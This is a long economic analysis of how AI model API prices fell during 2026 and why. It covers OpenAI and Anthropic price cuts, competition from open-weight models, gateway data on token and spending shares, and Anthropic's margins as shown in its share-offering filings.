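OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna on 26 June at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. On 30 July, three weeks after the model's launch, it cut those prices to $0.20 and $1.20. The same day, it cut the price of its mid-range model, Terra, by 20% and left the price of its strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, unchanged. On 21 August, OpenAI cut Sol's price by more than a fifth, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%* (2026). Input fell from $5 to $4 and output from $30 to $20, as a three-month promotion.

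OpenAI replaced both models on 22 September. GPT-6 Sol cost $2 for input and $10 for output, half GPT-5.6 Sol's promotional price. GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 and $0.50, half the old Luna's input price and less than half its output price. A month later a new Terra launched at $1 and $5, half Sol's rates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens* (2026).

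Anthropic cut its prices later and by less. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) called Anthropic the clearest holdout in July, when the other large American laboratories were cutting prices or launching cheap models. It had launched Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June at an introductory price of $2 and $10, down from $3 and $15 for Sonnet 4.6 in April, and it made that price permanent on 10 August. Opus 5.5, launched on 22 September, cost $4 and $20, a fifth less than Opus 5. Anthropic's price list from that autumn confirms these figures. The cheapest model on the list, Haiku 4.5, cost $1 and $5, the same as in April and ten times the price of GPT-6 Luna.

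Prices at the top of the range were steady for months. Claude Fable 5 launched in June at $10 and $50, and GPT-6 Astra launched in September at the same prices. Anthropic kept those prices for Fable 5.1, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported, but cut the price of cached input by 75%, to $0.25.

Top-tier prices then fell in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 and $40, with cached input at $0.20. The model seems to have launched around 9 November, judging by the launch offer terms described on claudefa.st. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November at lower rates than its predecessor's, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). OpenAI's price page lists it at the same $8 and $40 as Fable 5.2, with cached input at $0.40.

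The table shows the cost of OpenRouter's average agentic request of 86,200 tokens, with 90% of the input coming from the cache. Prices are in dollars per million tokens and are listed in the order input, cached input, output.

| Model line | Launch price | Price in November 2026 | One request, before and after (cents) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna (OpenAI) | 1 / 0.10 / 6 (June) | 0.10 / 0.01 / 0.50 | 2.14 → 0.21 | 90% |
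| Sol (OpenAI) | 5 / 0.50 / 30 (June) | 2 / 0.10 / 10 | 10.69 → 3.34 | 69% |
| Opus (Anthropic) | 5 / 0.50 / 25 (July) | 4 / 0.20 / 20 | 10.26 → 6.67 | 35% |
| Astra (OpenAI) | 10 / 1 / 50 (September) | 8 / 0.40 / 40 | 20.52 → 13.35 | 35% |
| Fable (Anthropic) | 10 / 1 / 50 (June) | 8 / 0.20 / 40 | 20.52 → 11.81 | 42% |

The newer models are also better than the ones they replaced, so these figures understate how far the price of a given capability has fallen. The figures exclude the charge for writing to the cache and any change in the number of tokens a model uses.

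Cheaper cached input accounts for much of the fall in prices at the top of the market. Fable 5.1's only price change, a cut to the price of cached input, reduced the cost of this request by 28%, from 20.52 to 14.76 cents. Free Press Journal reported savings of about 25% on typical work and up to 45% on heavily agentic work. Woolf estimated savings of 70 to 75%, which is too high for a request like this one. Cached input made up only 37% of the bill before the cut, so the saving could not have been larger than that.

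Customers paid less per token but spent more in total. Woolf cites data from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many providers' models, in which the average cost per token in October was 43.3% of its April level. The drop reflects both price cuts and customers moving to cheaper models.

As list prices fell, providers also introduced surcharges for faster service. Anthropic sells a faster version of Fable 5.2 for twice the normal price. OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for its fastest service on GPT-6.2 Astra and plans to raise that to six times in March 2027. Customers who want the fastest service may therefore pay more for Astra than they paid for its predecessor at the standard rate.

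### Lower serving costs

OpenAI and Anthropic both attributed their price cuts to cheaper serving. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing power than Opus 5 and that the price reflects this. Such claims are hard to check for a new model because its size, quality and price all change at once.

Luna's July price cut is easier to examine because the model itself stayed the same. Proprietary providers had seldom repriced an existing model before, but OpenAI did it twice in the summer of 2026.

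OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten some of the software that runs on the chips, which helped cut the cost of serving by 20%, and that the model's experiments had made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If the two gains are separate, they reduce the cost by about 30%. Charging 20 cents for every dollar previously charged would cover the remaining 70% only if the old cost was no more than 29 cents per dollar. So either OpenAI had launched Luna at more than three times its serving cost, or it had larger savings that it didn't quantify, or it was now selling at a loss.

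The timing also weakens the cost explanation. OpenAI wrote that the new prices reflected years of improvements, but most of those years had already passed when it set Luna's launch price. The halving of serving costs that The Information reported on 30 June also came before OpenAI set that price. OpenAI seems to have measured its gains on Sol, yet it did not cut Sol's price when it cut Luna's.

Ten days before the price cut, Rolfes argued that cheap models were already subsidised. Rolfes estimated that a frontier model costs $6 to $8 per million output tokens to serve, which would have made Luna unprofitable even at $6. That is very unlikely to be right, because the estimate applies one cost to every model. DeepSeek's figures for a single day in 2025 imply a cost of about 30 cents per million output tokens for a large mixture-of-experts model. A small model like Luna could probably earn a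 profit at $1.20, and a very large one at $6.

Even a company with no rivals would pass on some of its cost savings, because lower prices bring in more work. But the Luna price cut was much deeper than the savings OpenAI described.

### Competition from open-weight models

Prices fell by 90% on the cheapest models, where open-weight substitutes are good enough for most of the work, and by 35 to 42% on the strongest models, where substitutes come out months later. We would expect this pattern if open-weight models limit what proprietary providers can charge.

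News reports also attribute price cuts partly to open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) linked the July cut to pressure from cheaper Chinese models. Two weeks later, Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that American labs were releasing cheaper models to keep customers who were switching to Chinese ones. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reported that business customers at one of the publication's conferences credited both open models and cheaper releases from OpenAI and Anthropic with keeping their costs down.

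The evidence is mixed on whether open-weight models forced OpenAI to cut Luna's price in July. Before the cut, Luna already cost less per task ($0.21) than GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with the same score on Artificial Analysis's index. By that measure, no open-weight model was forcing OpenAI to lower the price. But Woolf pointed out that Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on the chart OpenAI published with the cut. Techzine reported that DeepSeek had cut V4 Pro's output price from $3.48 to $0.87 per million tokens in the spring. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (2026) noted that Luna's new price was close to V4 Pro's.

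The next day DeepSeek released an improved V4 Flash. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the model scored 50 on the index at $0.03 per task, while Luna scored 51 at $0.05 after its price cut. Without the cut, Luna would have cost seven times as much as an open-weight model that scored one point lower. OpenAI may have cut the price because it expected a release like this, or the timing may have been luck.

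There was a closer match in September, when DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash around the 10th and GPT-6 Luna followed on the 22nd. At Luna's launch price, the agentic request above cost almost exactly what it costs on V4.1 Flash at off-peak hours. But this depends on the share of input that comes from the cache. If that share were 99%, Luna would cost about 50% more than V4.1 Flash, and with no caching it would cost a third less. The similar cost is therefore not clear evidence that a proprietary company set its price against an open-weight one.

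OpenAI did not raise Luna's price after DeepSeek raised V4 Flash's in August, which suggests that the open-weight price was not the only thing keeping Luna's price down. If it had been, OpenAI would have had some room to charge more.

### Rivalry between proprietary companies

Many of the price changes came in pairs. GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out 90 minutes after Opus 5.5, according to The News International's *OpenAI cuts API prices in half for GPT-6 Sol, Luna models* (2026). A week later OpenAI halved the price of cached input on GPT-6.1 Sol to 5% of the ordinary input price, the same proportion as on Opus 5.5. No company can redesign its prices in 90 minutes, so the September launches are better evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic watch each other than that one company's cut caused the other's.

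Rivalry between proprietary providers has led to an 80% price cut before, despite Woolf's doubt that rivalry alone could explain one. In June 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to OpenAI's o3 at a quarter of the price, and OpenAI responded by cutting o3's price by 80%, according to 心怡. Rivalry with Anthropic is a poor explanation for Luna's price cut, since Anthropic left Haiku 4.5 at $1 and $5. But OpenAI had other proprietary rivals selling cheap models. Google released three small Gemini models in July, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5.

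In the middle of the range, rivalry with Anthropic explains OpenAI's pricing better than competition from open-weight models does. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol four weeks after Anthropic launched Opus 5 at a similar price. Rolfes had written in July that a cut of 15% or more to an OpenAI or Anthropic flagship's price before 31 August would mean the market was in a real price war and not just dividing into cheap and premium segments. OpenAI's cut met that test ten days before the deadline, but it was temporary, and Anthropic kept its own flagship prices unchanged until September.

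Competition's effect on prices is hardest to judge for the strongest models. OpenAI priced GPT-6 Astra at $10 for input and $50 for output, which matched Anthropic's prices and doubled the input price of OpenAI's previous flagship. When the price fell to $8 and $40, the two companies again ended up charging the same. They might match because they are close rivals and neither dares to charge more, or because they have few other competitors and are content not to undercut each other. Only the second would worry customers, but they can't tell from list prices which is true.

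Open-weight models may have influenced the November cuts. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's index, on 4 November, about five days before Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at a lower price. The order of events is suggestive, but five days is a very short time in which to decide a price. The largest cut among the top models came earlier and owed little to open weights. Quartz (2026) reported that Fable 5 launched at $10 and $50, 60% less than the $25 and $125 charged for the restricted Mythos Preview. That was a month before Kimi K3 gave customers an open-weight model close to Fable 5's level.

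### Why the pattern fits every explanation

Each cause could produce the same tiers. Open-weight models are closest to proprietary ones at the cheap end, but proprietary rivals are also most numerous there because small models cost less to build. Techniques such as distillation can lower the cost of a small model faster than that of a large one. A company's own cheaper model can also limit what it charges for its flagship. GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matched GPT-6 Astra at a much lower price, which gave OpenAI's customers a reason to resist Astra's price regardless of what Moonshot or Anthropic did.

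Lower costs and competition also work together to reduce prices. A company can cut prices deeply without losing money only if its costs are low enough, and it has a strong reason to do so only if customers could leave. Statistical estimates haven't separated the causes either. For example, the MIT estimate of the competition effect doesn't show whether the competition comes from open-weight models or from other proprietary ones.

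The evidence that open-weight models limit proprietary prices is strongest for cheap models. OpenAI cut Luna's price by much more than its stated savings, bringing it close to DeepSeek's price. The evidence is weakest for the most expensive models, whose customers lose the most money when a model fails.

Proprietary providers sometimes undercut open-weight models. According to 心怡, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, it was the strongest open-weight model of the day and cost $3 for input and $15 for output, the same as the standard price of Anthropic's Sonnet. By late September OpenAI was selling GPT-6.1 Sol for a third less. K3 needs 64 or more chips to run well, so few hosts can compete to sell it, which can keep its price up.

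## Where customers send their tokens and their money

Proprietary providers can lose revenue by cutting prices or losing customers. The best public record of customers' choices comes from gateways such as OpenRouter and Vercel, which route requests to many companies' models. On both, open-weight models now process most of the tokens, but customers still spend most of their money on proprietary models.

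### Two gateways

OpenRouter's 2026 study covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens and 209 billion requests from December 2025 to November 2026. Open-weight models handled 31% of the tokens in the week of 1 December 2025, 73% in the week of 9 November 2026 and 78% two weeks later. Yet OpenRouter found that proprietary models still received nearly three-quarters of spending.

The open-weight share had fallen before this rise. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked OpenRouter's traffic using figures collected from its website. By its count, the open-weight share rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then dropped back to 25% by December as customers took up xAI's proprietary Grok Code Fast 1 and similar models. A single popular release could reverse the trend again.

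Vercel's monthly reports show a similar shift. Open-weight models processed 11% of its gateway's tokens in April 2026. By June they processed 29%, on less than 4% of spending (Vercel, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens*, 2026). They had 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending in July (Vercel, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*, 2026), and 56% of tokens and 14% of spending in August (Kitson, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, 2026). By mid-October their token share had passed 70% (heise online, 2026).

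Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, so private discounts do not appear in its spending figures. It also counts only four developers as open-weight (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), so the true open-weight share of tokens is probably somewhat higher.

### What a token sells for

The two kinds of share imply a price ratio:

price ratio = (proprietary spending share ÷ proprietary token share) ÷ (open-weight spending share ÷ open-weight token share)

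On both gateways, a proprietary token sold on average for roughly eight times as much as an open-weight one. To get this ratio, we divide each group's share of spending by its share of tokens, then divide the proprietary result by the open-weight one. For Vercel in August it is (86 ÷ 44) ÷ (14 ÷ 56), or 7.8, the same figure Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reached in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*. For OpenRouter in early November, taking proprietary models' "nearly three-quarters" of spending as 74%, it is (74 ÷ 27) ÷ (26 ÷ 73), or 7.7.

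| Gateway and month (2026) | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, June | 29% | under 4% | about 10 or more |
| Vercel, July | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 |
| Vercel, August, from Kitson | 56% | 14% | 7.8 |
| OpenRouter, early November | 73% | about 26% | 7.7 |
| OpenRouter, late November | 78% | about 26% | 10.1 |

The ratio fell in July because customers started buying more expensive open-weight models. Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 sold for more than eleven times DeepSeek's average price per token, and they accounted for the whole increase in open-weight spending.

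The ratio is an average over whatever customers bought, so it does not compare equally good models. Anthropic accounts for much of it. In July the company received 65.1% of customer spending through Vercel for 29.8% of the tokens, and its tokens sold for about nine times the price of open-weight ones. Tokens from everyone else, mostly OpenAI, Google and other proprietary companies, sold for only about three times the open-weight price.

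OpenAI's sales split the same way. Kitson reports that from 4 to 16 September, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol made up 27% of OpenAI's tokens on Vercel and 71% of the spending on its models, so their tokens sold on average for between six and seven times as much as those of OpenAI's cheaper models. Some of the gap between open-weight and proprietary models comes from differences in model size.

### Growth in tokens and growth in spending

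OpenRouter says that from early January to late November 2026, paid tokens grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold, so the average price per token fell 84% (8.4 ÷ 52 is 0.16). The study also reports 25-fold growth in tokens and 9-fold growth in spending, but those figures compare whole years, so they average over the period when prices were falling.

The move to open-weight models explains part of the fall in price. If a proprietary token always cost eight times as much as an open-weight one, raising the open-weight share from 31% to 73% would halve the average price. To account for the full 84% fall, the average price within the two groups must also have dropped by about two-thirds, through price cuts, more caching and moves to smaller models. Prices fell most for agents, from an average of $1.00 per million tokens in early January to $0.12 in early November, compared with a fall from $0.82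 to $0.41 for people.

Proprietary companies' sales on OpenRouter grew quickly over the year even though their share of tokens fell. Total spending on the platform grew 8.4-fold, and proprietary models received about three-quarters of that spending at the end of the year. Even if they had received all of it in January, spending on them must have grown roughly sixfold, and it grew by more if they had received less.

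### The customers that gateways miss

Gateways attract developers who care about price and like to switch. Demirer and colleagues describe OpenRouter's customers as disproportionately young companies and start-ups building apps. Gateway data leave out businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and consumers with monthly subscriptions.

OpenRouter's customers are also a small part of the market. OpenRouter processed 182 trillion tokens in the week of 9 November. At the average prices above, with agents sending 79% of the tokens, customers paid roughly $33 million that week, or $1.7 billion a year. Enterprise spending on AI had reached $177 billion by September, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). That total includes applications as well as model access, but it suggests that OpenRouter handles around 1% of the money.

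Large companies have been slower than developers to adopt open-weight models. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports that these models had 7.3% of enterprise tokens in July, based on an index of customer use from Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses. Their share on Vercel's gateway that month was 36%. By November the Databricks share was 30.9%, about the same as Vercel's in June. Business customers seem to be following the same path as developers, several months later.

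Menlo Ventures found a lower share for open models, with 19% of enterprise usage in 2026, up from 11% a year before, and 4% of spending. By the formula above, a proprietary token cost between five and six times as much as an open-model token. Menlo, a venture capital firm, has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in showing that companies pay for the strongest models. But the gateways' figures for Anthropic are higher than Menlo's.

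| Source | Share of spending that went to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, 2026 | 55% of enterprise API spending |
| Vercel, August, from Kitson | 64% of all spending on the gateway |
| Databricks, early November, from Blake | 70.1% of spending on proprietary models |

Data on business adoption point the same way. *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption* reports that 34.4% of businesses in the Ramp AI Index used Anthropic in April and 32.3% used OpenAI, the first time Anthropic had led. The index counts how many businesses use each company but does not measure how much they spend.

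Some of the missing use would favour open-weight models. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines pays no one by the token, so gateways and surveys of API spending don't record that use. Nobody has a good estimate of how large it is.

A large share of tokens can also come from a small share of customers. In June, open-weight models processed 29% of Vercel's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran any of them in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

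### Sending each job to the cheapest adequate model

Customers who want to save money without giving up the strongest models usually use routing, sending routine work to a cheap model and hard cases to an expensive one. A router can predict from each request which model is needed. Alternatively, in a cascade, the software tries the cheap model first, checks the answer and passes failures to the expensive one.

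A cascade, which tries a cheap model first and an expensive one only if the cheap one fails, saves money when the cheap model's success rate is higher than its price divided by the expensive model's price. If the expensive model costs eight times as much, the cheap one only has to succeed more than one time in eight. This assumes that checking an answer costs almost nothing, which is true of code that can be run against tests but seldom true of a legal summary.

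Published savings vary with the test. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites two well-known results. A cascade called FrugalGPT cut costs by up to 98% while matching the best single model. RouteLLM, which is trained on people's preferences between answers, cut costs by 85% on a conversation test and 45% on a general knowledge test. Both results come from research benchmarks with known answers, so a company should expect smaller savings.

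Many practitioners think companies have been buying more capability than they need. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) quotes Dhruv Amin, whose company Anything makes an app-building tool, comparing the use of a frontier model for every task to "chartering a jet to cross the street". It also quotes Dheeraj Pandey of the software company DevRev, who says open-weight and frontier models are almost equally accurate on business tasks, based on a benchmark that DevRev designed.

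The dating app Tinder estimated in January that it would spend about $1 million on AI over the year, but by July the estimate had risen to $10 million, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times article. Tinder now sends some of its users' requests to open-weight models. Its technology chief, Vinay Kuruvila, said models such as Astra and Fable were already good enough for about 90% of its tasks, so a better frontier model would add little there.

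The American telecoms company AT&T uses about 45 billion tokens a day. It runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and aims for 70% within a year. Its data and AI chief, Andy Markus, said that cost matters a lot at that volume and that AT&T moves a task to an open model when accuracy does not drop noticeably. AT&T also tunes open models on its own data, and on some tasks they match or beat proprietary ones.

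AT&T's plan shows why shares of spending can mislead. Suppose the work is split in the same proportions as the tokens, proprietary tokens cost eight times as much as open-weight ones, and the whole job would cost $100 on proprietary models.

| Share of work on open models | Paid for proprietary models | Paid for open models | Total | Proprietary share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $0 | $100 | 100% |
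| 40% | $60 | $5 | $65 | 92% |
| 70% | $30 | $8.75 | $38.75 | 77% |

If AT&T raised the share of its tokens going to open-weight models from 40% to 70%, it would pay proprietary companies half as much, but their share of its spending would drop only from 92% to 77%. OpenRouter's spending split, roughly three-quarters proprietary and one-quarter open-weight, is therefore consistent with proprietary companies losing much of their revenue from each customer. Only growth in the total amount of work can offset those losses.

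Companies can also have reasons other than cost to route work to open-weight models. Digital Realty, a data centre operator, built an internal chat system on them so that customer data never reaches an outside frontier model.

It is less certain how many firms systematically route work among models. High-volume customers on Vercel's gateway use more than 30 models on average, according to its *AI Gateway production index*. Demirer and colleagues, using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud up to mid-2025, found that about half of firms used more than one model in a given month, up from a quarter two years earlier. Most of these firms still sent over 90% of their tokens to a single model, which looks more like trying out alternatives than dividing the work. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so its customers had fewer options than Vercel's.

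### How demand responds to price

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in use for each 1% fall in price. Lower prices raise total spending if the elasticity is above 1, reduce it if the elasticity is below 1, and leave it unchanged if the elasticity is exactly 1.

Two studies of OpenRouter differ widely on how much price affects use. *State of AI* (2026), which analysed 100 trillion tokens of mostly 2025 traffic, found that a model with a 10% lower price was used only 0.5% to 0.7% more, an elasticity of about 0.06. The estimate compares different models, and more expensive ones are usually better, so differences in quality hide much of the effect of price.

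Demirer and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing hosts that sell the same model and tracking their prices daily. They found an elasticity just above 1, which is still surprisingly low for hosts that run identical weights. Customers must care about something besides price, and Demirer and colleagues found that faster hosts charge more, although speed explains only some of the price differences.

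The elasticity for the whole market is probably lower still, because a host that cuts its price wins some of its new customers from other hosts. Demirer and colleagues concluded that falling prices are unlikely to increase total spending in the short run, but they called their estimates preliminary. The estimates do not appear in the abstract of a later version, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis.

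Token use on OpenRouter grew much more in 2026 than these elasticities would predict. With an elasticity of 1, an 84% fall in price would have raised token use about sixfold and left spending flat. Token use actually rose 52-fold. The remaining factor of more than eight came from other causes, such as agents that could do more and new customers joining the platform. The long-run elasticity may also be higher, because firms have more time to build products around cheap tokens over eleven months than over a few days.

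Price alone cannot explain the move to open-weight models either. Demirer and colleagues estimated that in 2025 an open-weight model cost 87% less than a proprietary one with the same benchmark score. Customers already had that discount in December 2025, when open-weight models had only a quarter to a third of the tokens. OpenRouter attributes the change to open-weight models becoming good enough to work as agents during 2026.

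### Savings left unclaimed

Nagle and Yue estimated how much customers could have saved in 2025 by switching from proprietary models to open-weight ones that cost less and scored better on benchmarks. They extended the result from OpenRouter to the whole market and put the saving at about $25 billion a year.

That figure is best treated as an upper limit. It depends on the assumption that benchmark scores capture everything customers want, and open-weight models tend to do better on public tests than on private ones. Extending it to the whole market also requires assuming that companies with direct contracts would save as much as OpenRouter's developers. Demirer and colleagues suggested that customers may have passed up the discount because the scores miss real differences in ability, or because weaker brands, privacy worries or poorer support make open-weight models less attractive. The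 open-weight share of tokens on OpenRouter has since more than doubled, so customers there have now made part of the saving.

### New work or diverted work

Cheap models hurt proprietary companies much more if they take over work those companies used to sell than if they mostly do work that nobody would have bought at the old prices.

Vercel wrote that demand for Kimi K3 was "new rather than diverted", citing only a slight fall in the use of Moonshot's older models after K3 launched in July. This rules out K3 simply replacing those models, but customers could still have switched to it from Claude or GPT. In the same report, Vercel describes K3 and GLM-5.2 as the first open-weight models to take on a meaningful share of the work that proprietary companies used to dominate.

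The July totals allow a better test. Vercel's token volume grew 59% that month and spending grew 37%. Combining these with the shares gives the following changes:

| Vercel's gateway, June to July 2026 | Change in amount |
|---|---|
| Open-weight tokens | about +97% |
| All other tokens | about +43% |
| Google's tokens | about −29% |
| Spending on open-weight models | roughly tripled |
| All other spending | about +30% |

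Proprietary companies as a group sold more of everything, so open-weight models did not simply take their existing sales. Google, however, did lose business. Among personal assistants, it lost over half of its token share between June and July, and DeepSeek's share grew to more than three times its June level. Almost none of the spending Google lost went to DeepSeek, because customers who move a job to a much cheaper model keep most of what they used to pay.

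The earlier *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) also found that the effect depends on the model, with some releases mainly drawing in new users and others taking use from competing models. In the larger study that followed, new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly replaced older versions of Sonnet. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 grew quickly without any immediate fall in other models' use.

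Anthropic's customers behaved the same way in August 2026. Nine in ten Vercel teams that had been using Claude Fable 5 cut back, and its share of spending fell from 13.2% to 4.9%. More of them moved to Opus 5, which costs about half as much per token, than to any other model. Anthropic earned less per token but kept much of the work. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites figures showing that only 11% of enterprise teams changed provider in the past year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a company they already used. It concludes that businesses usually add suppliers instead of replacing them.

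Menlo Ventures estimates that 55% of AI spending comes from new budgets rather than existing software or labour budgets. This supports the idea that the market is growing, but the estimate covers AI as a whole and doesn't separate open-weight from proprietary models.

Gateway totals cannot settle where customers send their tokens and money, because each gateway records only its own traffic. OpenRouter's total rises when a company moves its existing Claude usage there from Anthropic, and falls when a customer starts running DeepSeek on its own servers instead, even if neither company's overall usage changes. Monthly figures also go out of date quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of six weeks.

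Records that follow the same customers over time are more informative, and Vercel has some for teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July. Three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. A quarter cut their cost per token by more than 30%. Another quarter paid at least 20% more per token, usually because they had started with cheap models and moved to more expensive ones. Cheap models therefore bring some customers to proprietary companies as well as taking others away.

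OpenRouter noted that weekly spending has not kept pace with token use since early October, and suggested that businesses have begun to manage their AI costs more urgently. If dollar spending on proprietary models fell while total use kept growing, that would be much stronger evidence that customers are replacing them than their falling share of tokens is.

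## What falling prices do to proprietary providers' margins

Spending on proprietary models grew in 2026 even as their prices and share of tokens fell. Whether the companies became more profitable depends on what they paid to serve the extra tokens and train the next models. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, so outsiders can now check its profitability in its accounts.

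### Three kinds of profit

Suppose a provider earns $100 in revenue. It spends $30 on the chips that process customers' requests, so its inference margin is 70%. It spends another $15 on other costs that grow with sales, such as customer support and the cut that cloud companies take for reselling its models. That leaves a gross margin of 55%. Training, research, salaries and marketing cost a further $50, so the operating profit is $5, or 5% of revenue. Companies classify costs differently, so one may count the cost of serving free users against its gross margin while another treats it as marketing.

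A provider can be worse off after a price cut even if its inference margin rises. If a model sells for $10 per million tokens and costs $4 to serve, the provider keeps $6, a 60% margin. The table shows what happens when competition forces the price down to $6, for three different falls in serving cost.

| New serving cost | Margin | Profit per million tokens | Tokens needed to earn as much as before |
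|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 (25% lower) | 50% | $3.00 | 2 times as many |
| $2.40 (40% lower) | 60% | $3.60 | 1.67 times |
| $1.50 (62.5% lower) | 75% | $4.50 | 1.33 times |

In the last row, the cost fell faster than the price, so the margin rose to 75%, but the provider still has to sell a third more tokens to earn the same total profit as before. Even if serving cost nothing, the profit would only return to $6, because the price fell by as much as serving used to cost.

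Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model, is an extreme case. The price of an average agentic request on it fell by 90% between June and November. If the margin was 60% both before and after, OpenAI needs about ten times as many requests to earn the same profit.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public, covered the first half of the year, when revenue was $16.3 billion and the operating loss was $693 million. An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. The table uses figures from Sacra's *Anthropic* and press accounts of the filing, with some first-quarter figures calculated by subtraction.

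| 2026, in billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Left after compute | 1.3 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Operating profit | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |

In the third quarter, Anthropic kept 42% of its revenue after paying for compute, down from 52%, but it kept more dollars in total because it sold so much more.

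Anthropic attributed the operating loss mainly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations and $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice. Such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. If short-term chips cost about 50% more than long-term ones, that premium alone would explain the fall in revenue per dollar of compute.

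Price cuts had a smaller effect. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back would raise revenue per dollar of compute from $1.72 to $1.78, recovering about a sixth of the fall from $2.08. The $600 million probably excludes revenue lost when customers moved from Claude Fable 5 to the cheaper Opus 5. The fourth quarter will be a harder test of margins, because Opus 5.5 launched only eight days before the third quarter ended and Anthropic cut Fable's price in November.

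Anthropic's second quarter may have looked better than it was because of discounted computing. The company rents chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and the newsletter Analytics Drift, citing SpaceX's filing, says Anthropic paid a reduced rate in May and June. A discount of about 40% over those two months would have equaled the quarter's operating profit.

In July, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) forecast in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* that Anthropic would be profitable in the third quarter, crediting its pricing power and margins. Anthropic reported a loss, but without the donation charge it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the forecast was more accurate than the reported loss suggests.

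The much larger net loss, $104 billion over nine months, has little to do with selling tokens. About $94 billion of it came from changes in the value of financing instruments, mostly notes that investors can exchange for shares, which count as a bigger liability when the company becomes more valuable. Over the same nine months, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash.

### What the margin estimates count

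Dividing revenue by compute costs doesn't give an inference margin because those costs include training, as *Anthropic’s IPO* (Lorica, 2026) points out about the same ratio. It does give a minimum, which is the margin if all the compute had served paying customers: 52% in the second quarter and 42% in the third. The actual margin rises with the share of compute that went into training.

| Share of compute spent serving customers | Inference margin, second quarter | Inference margin, third quarter |
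|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 42% |
| 70% | 66% | 59% |
| 50% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 86% | 83% |

These floors help in judging earlier estimates, such as press reports that put Anthropic's 2025 gross margin at about 40%. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, and its reported ratios imply that it spent about $7.4 billion on compute. The *Private Company Research Note*, a weak source, puts training at about $4.1 billion of that. A 40% margin would allow at most $2.8 billion for serving customers. That would leave about half a billion dollars of compute spending for free users, staff and everything else, which is plausible.

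Before the filing came out, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% for the second quarter of 2026. That looks too low, since compute of every kind took only 48% of revenue, but it could be right if other costs of sale were large.

The cloud companies' cut could be one such cost. According to the *Private Company Research Note*, Anthropic books sales through cloud resellers at the full price the customer pays. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100, the cloud company keeps $25, and serving costs $30. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and a 45% gross margin. A company that recorded only the $75 it received would report a 60% margin on the same sale.

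Estimates of the inference margin are higher. Galileo Research (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis finding that this margin rose from 38% to over 70% while annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $44 billion. Based on the table above, an inference margin of 70% in the second quarter would mean that about three-fifths of compute was used to serve customers.

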